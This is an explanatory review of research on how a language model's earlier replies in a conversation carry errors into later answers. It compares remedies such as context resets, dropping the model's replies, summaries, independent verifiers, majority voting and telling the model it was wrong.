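# Fresh-context verification and context resets as remedies for accumulated errors in language models

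## Why do a model's earlier mistakes keep affecting its later answers?

Fresh-context verification and context resets are two ways to deal with mistakes that a language model has already made. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, reads text and writes a continuation. In fresh-context verification, a separate run of a model checks a piece of work without seeing the conversation that produced it. In a context reset, the user or the software ends the conversation and starts an empty one, sometimes with a short note about where things stood. Both remedies change what the model reads and leave the model itself unchanged.

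A model keeps no memory of a conversation between one answer and the next. When a user sends a fifth message, the chat program sends the model the whole transcript, from the first message to the fifth, and the model works from that text. The "memory" features of chat products mostly work the same way, by adding stored notes to the text. All the text a model reads before producing its next output is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. Each message from the user or the model is a turn. A full history is a context that contains every earlier turn, including the model's own replies, and most chat programs send one by default. A fresh context contains none of the model's earlier replies.

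A model's earlier replies become part of its input, and they stay in the transcript "right or wrong and unflagged either way", as Şenol (2026) puts it in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*. A carry-over error occurs when an earlier mistake reappears in a later reply or shapes it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real chat. A user asked for code that draws a map of some data with a method called UMAP, and three messages later asked for a different method, t-SNE, instead. With its old code still in the context, the model copied a UMAP setting into the t-SNE code, which introduced a bug. When the earlier reply was removed, the model wrote correct code. Huang and colleagues had another model look for such cases in 729 replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and it flagged 104 of them, about one in seven.

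### Snowballing inside a single answer

The effect does not require a long conversation. In 2023, language models still tended to answer first and explain afterwards, and *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) based an experiment on this tendency. It used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime (it always was). The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had). Each question in the third listed twelve flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a route existed between two of them (it never did). A model cannot answer such questions reliably in a single step of computation, and justifying a wrong answer requires a false claim, such as an incorrect factorisation or a flight that is not on the list.

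ChatGPT and GPT-4, both from OpenAI, opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and were mostly wrong. ChatGPT got 39.87% of the questions right on average and GPT-4 only 16.6%. Asked about 9677, which is prime, GPT-4 denied that it was and offered 13 × 745 as the factorisation. (That product is 9685.)

Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim from each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new session, without the original exchange. For example, they might ask whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT recognised 67.37% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87.03%. In the published version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat, which recognised 93.67%. The models therefore had the knowledge to reject most of these claims, but produced them as explanations after already answering "No".

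The question in the separate session was easier than the original, since checking one factor takes less work than testing for primality. The percentages also cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the models would have rejected true ones, and that rate matters a lot for anyone using a fresh session as a checker. But the same model gave a different verdict on the same claim when its context contained different text, and every remedy in this field relies on that effect.

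When asked to think step by step before answering, neither GPT model made any errors on the senator questions, and both got at most 10% of the prime questions wrong. The same instruction helped much less when Zhang and colleagues combined three such simple problems into one question, and both models were wrong more than half the time. Current models routinely reason before they answer, which should make the hasty "No" rarer. But reasoning first does not change replies already in the transcript.

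### What happens when the facts arrive one at a time

A conversation gives a model many more chances to commit to an answer early than a single question does. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts performance. They took about 600 tasks with complete instructions and turned them into sharded tasks, in which the user reveals the instructions piece by piece over several turns.

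One of the tasks asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he builds 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will get three hours, but the right answer is five. When the message about melting arrives, the model has to drop an answer it has already worked out and explained in the transcript.

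Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, software commands, arithmetic word problems, table captions and document summaries. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction, or shard, per turn. With ten runs of every combination, there were more than 200,000 conversations. All the models did worse when the instruction arrived in shards, and their scores were on average 39% lower than when they got everything at once. Laban and colleagues also put all the shards into one message as a bulleted list. Scores then averaged 95.1% of those for the original instruction, so the rewording caused little of the drop. In the conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out that the scoring favours the sharded conversations, because it counts the best of several attempts, while a model that gets the whole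 instruction has only one.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Near-best scores on a task fell by about 16%, but the gap between a model's good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. The model could often still do the task, and whether it did depended on how that particular conversation had gone. (This is part of why the paper advises users to restate everything and start again.)

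Early guesses account for much of the damage. On the code and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the model first offered a full answer in the opening fifth of the exchange, and 64.4 when it did so in the final fifth. The models decided for themselves when to answer, so some of that difference may reflect which problems invited a quick guess. Answers also grew with each attempt, as one would expect if the models kept adding to their first attempt instead of discarding it. The last answers were 20 to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction, and even the correct Python programs were 27% longer. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, the two models in the group that reason at length before replying, did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions that the user never made.

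The effect doesn't occur on every task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini performed no worse on a translation task when they received it two sentences at a time, because no new sentence changed the translation of the earlier ones. Performance drops when a later message changes the whole answer.

Newer models still show the drop, though it is smaller for some. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the losses ranged from .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to .224 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that the problem persists in systems that look up documents before answering, but that at least one model keeps nearly all of its single-message performance. According to *Found in Conversation* (2026), training a model on its own behaviour when given complete instructions can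 close most of the gap.

There is some dispute about what the drop means. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, not to a lack of ability. The bulleted-list control supports the claim that the models have the ability. A misunderstanding would affect the choice of remedy, because deleting the model's replies cannot supply something the user never said. In the sharded test, however, the user has said everything by the last turn, and most of the drop remains.

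### What the model can see at turn t

In Şenol's notation, uₜ is the user's message at turn *t* and rₜ is the model's reply, so turn 7 includes the user's seventh message and the answer to it. Each remedy determines what goes into the context before the model writes rₜ.

A constructed example, adapted from a warehouse ledger that Şenol uses, shows how the choices differ. A user keeps a stock count by chat and asks for the new total after every message. The warehouse starts with 100 crates. Over the next five messages 20 go out, 15 come in, 10 go out, 30 come in and 25 go out, and the model correctly reports 90. In the seventh message 40 crates arrive, which brings the total to 130, but the model replies 120. In the eighth message 12 crates leave, so the right answer is 118.

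| Context | What the model reads at turn t | Is the wrong 120 in view at turn 8? | Are the user's stock entries in view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | u₁, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁, uₜ | Yes | Yes |
| Last exchange only | uₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, uₜ | Yes | Only the last two |
| User turns only | u₁, …, uₜ | No | Yes |
| Summary | sₜ₋₁, uₜ | Depends on who wrote the summary | Usually only the total |
| Work alone, for a reviewer | The claimed count and whatever comes with it | Yes, as a claim to check | Only if someone attaches them |
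| Current message alone | uₜ | No | Only the last one |

With the full history, the easiest thing for the model to do is subtract 12 from 120 and answer 108. It could recheck the entries, which are all there, and find 118, but nothing in the transcript marks 120 as wrong. If it answers 108, each later total will agree with the one before it. Şenol describes this as locking onto a wrong state, where the replies stay fluent and consistent with one another and only someone who knows the real count can see the error.

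If the context keeps only the user turns, the model no longer sees its incorrect total of 120. It has to add up all eight entries again, so it could make a new mistake in any of the seven additions, but it cannot copy the old one. This context also removes the six correct totals, and the model could not have followed a request such as "take 12 off the figure you just gave me". Resampling, which means asking the same question several times in separate calls, also prevents the answers from influencing each other.

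Whether a summary removes the error depends on how it is produced. If a program keeps the ledger and supplies the line "130 crates", the model subtracts 12 and gets 118. Şenol's summaries were similarly produced by an exact solver. In practice, the model usually writes its own summary from the full history, a step known as compaction, and it may well write "120 crates". The summary then keeps the error but drops the entries that could have exposed it. The same can happen with a handoff note, the written record passed to the new context after a reset.

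An independent verifier is a separate model call that receives the work without the conversation. It can check the claim "120 after the seventh" by adding up the entries, but only if it receives the list of entries along with the claim. It returns only a verdict, so another step still has to correct the ledger.

The current message alone, "12 crates left, how many remain?", can't be answered, because removing the mistake also removed the opening stock figure. But Huang and colleagues estimated that 36.4% of the later user messages in their sample of real chats could stand on their own.

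### Anchoring and length

Earlier text can hurt a model's later answers in two ways, and a reset addresses both. One is anchoring, where the model uses its own earlier answer as the starting point for the next, as with the 120. The other is length, since performance tends to weaken as the context grows, even when nothing in it is false. Laban and colleagues saw a sign of this in their summary task, where the user supplied new documents at every turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations went to documents from the latest turn and 8% to those from the second and third, so material in the middle was getting less use.

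In an ordinary long chat, the context gets longer as the model's replies accumulate. Comparing a full history with a context that keeps only the user's turns can't separate the effect of the replies from the effect of length, because removing the replies also shortens the text. Şenol acknowledges this about his own comparison and claims only a net effect.

Li and colleagues separated the effect of the earlier replies' length from the effect of their content. They replayed finished sharded conversations with each earlier reply replaced by the single word "Acknowledged", and then again with that word repeated to match the length of the original reply. On the 264 conversations that went through both versions, scores rose by .069 with the short replacement and by .068 with the long one. Restoring the length made almost no difference, so the gain came from removing the content. Some conversations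 that had gone well got worse, since earlier replies can also be useful. These were short exchanges, however, so they provide little evidence about an agent, a model working through a long task with tools, that has accumulated hundreds of pages of text.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar check on the real chats. They took 96 replies that their judge had flagged for carrying something over, replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the 96 new answers showed the problem. Some would probably have been clean on a second try anyway, since the replies were chosen because they had gone wrong once, but hardly all of them. In one case GPT-5.2 mistook the filler for its own writing and apologised for it, saying that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

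In the ledger example, keeping only the last exchange makes the context much shorter, but it leaves the wrong answer, 120, in place and drops the entries that contradict it. Shortening the context therefore helps with problems caused by length, but the anchoring remains until the wrong answer is removed or corrected.

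## How much accuracy returns when the model cannot see its earlier replies?

The most direct way to measure how much a model's earlier replies reduce its accuracy is to delete them, keep the user's messages, and ask for the answer again. Şenol did this with 48 maths problems from Laban and colleagues' test, each split across four to nine user messages. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4 Scout and Mistral-7B attempted each problem twice, once with the full history and once with only the user's messages so far. After each message, the model had to give a final answer or say it needed more information. Şenol scored the reply to the last message, by which point both versions contained the same facts.

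| Model | Solved with full history | Solved with user turns only | Solved only without the replies | Solved only with the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 (0.688) | 43 of 48 (0.896) | 12 | 2 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 (0.854) | 46 of 48 (0.958) | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 (0.063) | 17 of 48 (0.354) | 16 | 2 |

When the models could not see their earlier replies, GPT-4o-mini's failures fell from 15 to 5, and Mistral-7B went from solving almost none of the problems to about a third. When Mistral-7B could see its replies, it tended to keep asking for more information at the last turn, when the user had nothing left to add.

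The last two columns of the table give the statistical evidence. A problem that a model solves both with and without its earlier replies, or fails both ways, gives no evidence about their effect. Of the 144 pairs, 39 remain: 34 were solved only without the replies and 5 only with the full history. If the replies made no difference, either result would be equally likely in each of these pairs. Llama-4 Scout's split was 6 to 1, and a split at least that uneven would then have probability 2 × (1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 0.125, so chance could explain it. (The model also failed only seven problems with the full history, so it had little room to improve.) The same calculation gives 0.013 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.0013 for Mistral-7B, or 0.026 and 0.004 after correcting for testing three models. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 0.208 has a 95% interval from 0.063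 to 0.354.

The 0.208 gain is a net effect. Deleting the replies removes correct intermediate results along with the wrong answers, and it changes where each user message sits in the context, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reduced anchoring.

### How much of the loss comes back

Other sharded tests found gains of different sizes. Huang and colleagues ran four models on all 103 maths problems and recovered part of the lost accuracy by leaving out the models' earlier replies. In several of the conversations that recovered, the model had been relying on things it had made up. In one, a detail it invented early on persisted into the final answer. In another, it carried faulty reasoning through several turns and concluded that the problem was impossible.

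In one test on database queries, removing the model's earlier replies restored all the accuracy lost when requests were split across turns. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini answered 56.1% of the full set of 107 split queries correctly with the full history, 69.2% with only the user's turns, and 63.6% when all the user's messages were joined into one. The paper also reports much larger gains, such as a rise from 15.8% to 73.7% on Python functions with GPT-5-mini, but those come from problems chosen because the model had mostly failed them with the full history. A second attempt at such problems would go better even with the same context.

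Li and colleagues found a much smaller recovery. Across 2,973 replayed conversations on six kinds of task, replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" raised the average score from .550 to .577. Sharding had lowered their five models' scores by about .19 on average, so the replacement recovered roughly a seventh of the loss. The effect varied widely between tasks. Scores on software commands rose by .223, while scores on Python functions fell by .133. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by .149. Even scores on the maths tasks, which come from the same set that Şenol used, changed little.

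It isn't clear why the two studies differ so much on maths. Li and colleagues tested mostly stronger models than Şenol did. They also replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", while Şenol removed them, and a model may behave differently when it is given that placeholder than when it is given only the user's messages.

On the four kinds of task that Li and colleagues scored as simply right or wrong, 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed with the full history succeeded after the replacement (50.9%), while 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded then failed (14.7%). The net gain was 108 of 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points, with nearly two new failures for every three repairs. Some of these changes are noise, because a rerun with an unchanged history would also flip some outcomes. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their single-reply edits twice more, only 43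 gave the same kind of result all three times.

Those single-reply edits also give some idea of which replies cause the damage. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which sharding had clearly hurt, neutralised one reply at a time, and let the model redo everything after it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one such edit improved the final score. On average, neutralising a reply made no difference at 57.6% of the positions in a conversation, helped at 31.5% and hurt at 10.8%. A reply's distance from the end had almost no bearing on its effect, so a rule such as "drop everything but the last few messages" would not find the harmful ones.

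### What happens in ordinary chats

Sharded problems favour the user-turns-only context because their user messages, unlike those of real users, are designed to add up to a complete question. Huang and colleagues took 200 conversations from WildChat, a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations, and 150 from ShareLM, which pools chats with several models. Each conversation had five to ten exchanges, and subjects ranged from coding to creative writing. GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) answered each user message from the second onwards, both with the full history and with four reduced versions of it.

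Such chats have no answer key, so GPT-5 compared each reduced-context reply with the full-history reply and picked a winner or a tie on quality and on topic adherence. One researcher scored 80 comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74 and on topic adherence in 75. The table gives the number of models, out of four, for which the reduced context did at least as well as the full history.

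| What the model reads | Kept up on topic | Kept up on quality |
|---|---|---|
| User turns and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 4 | 3 |
| Last exchange and the current message | 4 | 3 |
| User turns only | 2 | 1 |
| Current message alone | 0 | 0 |

The summaries did best and often beat the full history. They also cut the median length of the new replies by about a quarter. One of the examples shows why that can be an improvement. A user had asked for a function to divide the text in a table into segments, and received a reply of some 36,000 characters. Three messages later the user asked for a different function, one that takes a plain piece of Hebrew text. With the long reply in view, the model rebuilt its old table-processing code and never wrote the function. With a one-sentence summary in its place, the model wrote what the user had asked for, in about a quarter of the length.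 (The summary was of a single reply and the user's own messages stayed in full, which makes this a gentler operation than compaction.)

Keeping only the last exchange worked well because many messages refer to nothing earlier. Keeping only the user's turns did worse than the sharded tests would suggest, but two features of the set-up put it at a disadvantage. First, the replies in the history came from the logs, so the model under test was usually reading another system's replies. When Huang and colleagues had each model build up its own replies instead, the user-turns-only context beat the full history for the DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models. Second, the judge also read the old replies, which may have inclined it towards answers that continued them. With a judge that saw only the user's turns, the two contexts often scored about the same.

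The search for carry-over errors in 150 of the WildChat conversations found them in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies. In the most common type, with 39 cases, the reply stuck to an earlier reading of the task after the user had changed it. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "reflect" on some code and got another version of the code. Another 30 cases involved reused code, such as the UMAP setting described earlier, and 27 repeated a false fact. The rest were mostly reasoning habits carried over from earlier replies. At least one carry-over error turned up in 59 of the 150 conversations. These counts depend on the judgments of another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose average confidence was only about 0.75, and the researchers checked only some of the cases by hand.

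The filler-text test described earlier cleared all 96 cases of the three main types, but it doesn't show that the new answers were better in other respects, and for some requests they can't have been.

### Which requests need the old reply

GPT-5 sorted the later user messages into three groups: 36.4% were new requests that can stand on their own, such as a question about how to call one Python function inside another, 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete feedback ("Use Python instead of Java for the code example"), and 33.1% were follow-ups without any ("Reflect on your response"). On new requests, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 did about as well without the earlier replies. On both kinds of follow-up, responses written with the full history won more often, though responses written from the user turns alone still won around 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

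It took so many because a model can often satisfy a follow-up by starting over. One user asked for a layout for a set of storage drives and replied to the proposal with corrections: less detail, far less data per year, some of it irreplaceable. The original request and those corrections are enough to produce a new layout. Another user asked for references to support a text and then wrote "The second one is not working". To act on that, a model needs to see the reply that contains the list, but no other earlier reply. Edits fall in between. A model asked for a more inviting opening can write a new piece that has one, but a user who liked the rest of the old piece loses it.

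*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* repeated the comparison on WildChat with GPT-5-mini and found a slightly different split. Showing the model only the user turns worked better than showing it the full conversation for new requests and for follow-ups with feedback, but worse for follow-ups without feedback.

A model's earlier replies can also be useful when the user never refers to them. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hy-MultiTurn* on Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one task, the user mentions a fact in passing, such as cat hair on the couch, and dozens of turns later asks for flowers for the house. A good answer leaves out lilies, which are toxic to cats. In another, the user keeps revising prices, dates or quotas, then asks for the current plan. Seventeen model configurations did each task with their own replies in the history,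 with only the user's turns, and with replies written by GPT-5.5.

| Task | Own replies | User turns only | GPT-5.5's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a fact mentioned in passing | 44.3 | 41.2 | 53.4 |
| Keep track of changing requirements | 61.3 | 75.1 | 75.4 |

When requirements changed, the models' own summaries and partial plans preserved outdated values, and removing them raised the average score by almost 14 points. Using GPT-5.5's replies instead worked equally well, so the presence of replies alone was not the problem. When a fact is mentioned in passing, such as the user's cat, a good reply helps by restating it as an explicit requirement ("pet-safe plants only"), which is easier to find later than a remark about the couch. These averages come from a single run with a single judge, and individual models vary widely. On the memory tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 35.0 to 16.6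 without its replies, while Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 48.5 to 69.6. On the changing requirements, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 50.1 to 73.9, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 87.8.

Removing the model's earlier replies fails completely when they hold the only record of something it has looked up. In a simulated phone-company help desk, a model runs diagnostic checks on a customer's line and then acts on the results, which appear on the model's side of the transcript. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports scores between 68.4% and 78.9% for three recent models with the full history. With the model's side removed, all 170 scored attempts failed. The model had no record of the checks it had already run, so it repeated them until it reached its step limit.

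### Asking several times and taking a vote

A model can still make a new mistake when it cannot see its earlier replies. Sampling several answers and keeping the most common one, often called self-consistency, guards against this. The samples also have to leave out the earlier replies. If five calls all have "120 crates" in the transcript, their answers are likely to agree on 108.

The arithmetic is simplest when there are only two possible answers. Suppose each call is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and five calls vote. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

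P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five independent calls are each correct with probability *p* = 0.6, the majority is correct with probability 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683. For *p* = 0.4 it is 0.317. Voting raises accuracy when *p* is above one half and lowers it when *p* is below, and more calls make the effect larger. With 25 calls the two figures become about 0.85 and 0.15.

The 0.6 here refers to a single question. A model that gets 60% of a test right may be reliably right on 60 questions in a hundred and reliably wrong on the other 40, in which case no amount of voting changes its score. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives measurements that split a test along these lines. GPT-OSS-120B checked coding agents' work against a list of yes-or-no criteria, nine times over. On the 80.2% of criteria where it was usually right, accuracy reached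 99.6% with seven votes. On the 19.8% where it was usually wrong, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven and zero with nine. (The zero is true by definition, since the same nine runs decided which criteria went into which group.)

Voting works worst when there are only two possible answers. With more, the wrong answers can scatter, and the right one can win with far less than half the votes. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the extreme example of an answer that appears 20% of the time and still wins because no two wrong answers agree. Arithmetic slips in the crate count would probably scatter like this, but misreadings of the question would not, because every call that misreads it the same way gets the same wrong number.

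Voting can hurt on hard multiple-choice questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The overall scores still rose slightly, from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen and from 0.273 to 0.313 for Llama, because a few questions gained a lot while most lost a little. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and they get most of these questions wrong, which is the condition under which the formula predicts harm.

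Stronger models face a different limit. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition maths problems to three open reasoning models and took the majority of 16 answers. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, at least one of the 16 answers was correct in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect judge choosing from those answers would have reached only 87.7%. More sampling from the same model barely helped. Ma and Zhang drew eight further answers and replaced the original vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. Requiring five or six of the eight to agree changed few answers, and requiring seven or eight changed none.

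*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that agreement among the samples is only a weak guide to when to trust the vote. In twelve combinations of model and test, the correlation between how often a model's samples agreed and whether its majority answer was right was always positive but never above 0.6. In Bahuguna's data, Llama-3-8B's majority answer was right on only 28.6% of the questions where its samples agreed most, a lower rate than on the questions where they agreed least.

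## Is it enough to tell the model that its earlier answer was wrong?

Users who notice a mistake usually leave it in place and write "that's wrong, try again". Unlike a reset, this keeps the rest of the conversation. It would be enough if models could ignore text that they can recognize as wrong. Most of the models that researchers have tested can't fully do this, though the strongest come fairly close.

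### Self-correction before and after reasoning models

In 2023 researchers claimed that several methods improved a model's answers by having it criticise and revise its own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having a model answer, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three times in four. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one.

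Earlier papers had reported gains because they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the same maths problems. But a second attempt at only the wrong answers can't lower the score, even if it ignores the first attempt, so the gain doesn't show that reviewing helped. The same applies when a user says "that's wrong" only about wrong answers. A useful test would compare reviewing the earlier answer with asking again in a fresh context.

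Reasoning models are a partial exception, because they check and backtrack before they reply. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment that planted errors in models' reasoning and let them continue. DeepSeek-R1 recovered, but every other model tested lost accuracy. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that extra self-correction steps add little for reasoning models, probably because they already do much of this correction before answering.

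A model can check a wrong idea and still keep it. *FoE* (2026) describes long reasoning in which a model reuses a wrong intermediate result and later makes a correction that changes the wording but keeps the error. In *TuringSpace* (2026), models solving spatial puzzles questioned a wrong first belief in 89.4% of attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. In 58 of the 293 failed attempts, the model worked out all or most of the correct solution, and in 36 of those 58 it then went back to its first belief.

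### A wrong draft in the context

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of how a failed attempt affects a reasoning model. The title refers to both the loss of accuracy when a wrong solution is in the context and the tendency of new solutions to repeat its structure. The test covered eleven models and eight tasks: four sets of competition maths problems, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions, a test of reading code, and the Game of 24, a number puzzle.

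First they ran eight open-weight models on every task in a fresh context and picked the three best on each. They then kept only problems that these three had solved at least twice and failed at least twice. This removed problems that were too easy or too hard, leaving, for example, 13 of the 30 problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each model attempted the remaining problems 16 times in a fresh context, 16 times with one wrong draft in the prompt, and 16 times with two. The drafts came from failed attempts by the three best models. They prompted the models to check each draft step by step, give a verdict, and then write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas.

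GPT-5 got 87.5% of the AIME 2025 problems right in a fresh context, 81.7% with one wrong draft and 82.7% with two. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model also from OpenAI, fell from 51.9% to 18.8% with one draft and 20.7% with two. GPT-5's loss with one draft was 12 answers out of 208, and its score on the AIME 2024 problems barely moved (88.8% to 88.1%). Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than four points on any of the four competitions. The open-weight models typically lost 10 to 20 points on competition maths and 23 to 36 on the general knowledge questions, which Cheng and colleagues did not give to the proprietary models.

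Two features of the set-up affect how far these numbers apply to an ordinary chat. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-OSS-20B was among the three best open models on AIME 2025, so on that benchmark both were reading other systems' mistakes. The drafts also left out the reasoning that produced them.

The instruction to check the draft also matters. When Cheng and colleagues removed it but kept the same kind of wrong draft in view, GPT-OSS-20B scored 46.6% on AIME 2025, so most of its drop in accuracy there depended on being told to check. On the Game of 24, removing the instruction made little difference. GPT-OSS-20B scored 78.3% in a fresh context, 41.6% with a wrong draft and the checking instruction, and 39.8% with the draft alone. The draft does harm by itself, but how much harm it does varies a lot with the prompt.

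### Labelling the draft as wrong

A model might lose accuracy simply because it fails to notice that the draft is wrong. To test this, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to state repeatedly that the draft's final answer was incorrect and must not be copied. They also separately examined the original runs in which a model had correctly judged the draft wrong on its own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2025.

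| Model | Fresh context | One wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled wrong | Runs where the model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 34.1 | 70.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 17.7 | 43.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 71.4 | 80.6 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.8 | 52.4 | 56.2 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 46.9 | 53.7 |

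The label did not bring any of these models back to its fresh-context score. It recovered more than half of the loss for Nemotron-32B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, and for Qwen3-32B. It did nothing for GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B did much worse with the label than without it. Cheng and colleagues correctly conclude that labels are insufficient, but labels help some models considerably.

On the general knowledge questions, five of the six models scored higher when given a draft labelled as wrong than in a fresh context. But these questions are multiple-choice, so knowing that one option is wrong makes them easier. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), telling small models only that their previous answer was incorrect also raised accuracy, by an average of 2.45%, and part of that gain came from having fewer options to choose from.

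The last column of the table is harder to interpret because it includes only runs in which the model reached the right verdict, and those are probably its better runs. Even with this advantage, GPT-OSS-20B stayed well below its fresh-context score on all four competitions, by more than 23 points on three of them. Both Nemotron models beat their fresh-context scores on all four. Recognising an error and recovering from it therefore seem to be separate abilities, and it isn't clear what in Nemotron's training makes the difference.

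Telling a chemistry model that its answer was wrong worked less well than asking the question again, according to tests at three stages of the model's training reported in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026). The model found the right answer about 6% of the time when told that its wrong answer was wrong, compared with about 17% when it answered the same question afresh. It also changed 22 to 32% of its correct answers when told that they were wrong, so it was treating the message as an instruction to change the answer.

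Adding the correct information doesn't fully cancel a wrong answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received all the evidence they needed, sometimes after an earlier turn that gave a wrong answer. When the assistant itself had confidently stated the wrong answer, Nemotron lost 16.1 points and gpt-oss only 2.0. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss 12.6.

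### How close the new answer stays to the old one

Researchers can use the Game of 24 to measure how much of a draft a model keeps in its next attempt. The player gets four numbers and must combine them, using each once, to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation at each fork. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of single-item insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into another.

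Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, and the wrong draft is (7 + 8 ÷ 8) × 4, which makes 32. The solution (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 makes 24 and is at distance 1, since only the plus sign changes. The solution 7 × 8 − 8 × 4 also makes 24 but is at distance 5, since it requires deleting the plus and the division, changing the outer multiplication to a minus, and inserting two new multiplications. A model that always gives the first solution is working from the draft. Here the draft was nearly right and staying close to it works, so a short distance is not in itself a failure.

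Cheng and colleagues compared solutions that models wrote from scratch with solutions they wrote after a wrong draft. The solutions written after a draft were more similar to it, even when the prompt labelled the draft wrong. For most models, this was also true when the model itself had judged the draft wrong. Removing the line that allowed models to reuse sound ideas made little difference. So the draft influences the method of solution, and a warning not to copy the final answer doesn't remove that influence.

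Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found the same pull toward earlier answers in programming. Small coding models retried tasks they had failed, and Verma compared each new program with the previous one. When the prompt included the failed program, 33 to 68% of the retries were near-copies of it, compared with 2 to 14% when the model got only the original task again.

### Feedback that explains the mistake

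Telling a language model only that its answer was wrong gives it very little information. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) formalizes this in a mathematical model of repeated attempts. Ruling out one failed solution leaves almost all the other wrong ones, so a history of failures hardly narrows the search. Using that history beats fresh sampling only if the language model can find the earliest wrong step, even if it can do so only after making the same mistake several times, and can restart from before that step.

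Across experiments, most of a correction's effect comes from its explanation. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model that could see its own wrong answer fixed it 23.3% of the time after a correct note that gave no reason, and 71.4% of the time when the note gave one. But false reasons can also persuade a model. After a wrong note, the model abandoned 1.9% of its correct answers when the note gave no reason and 20.5% when it gave a false one.

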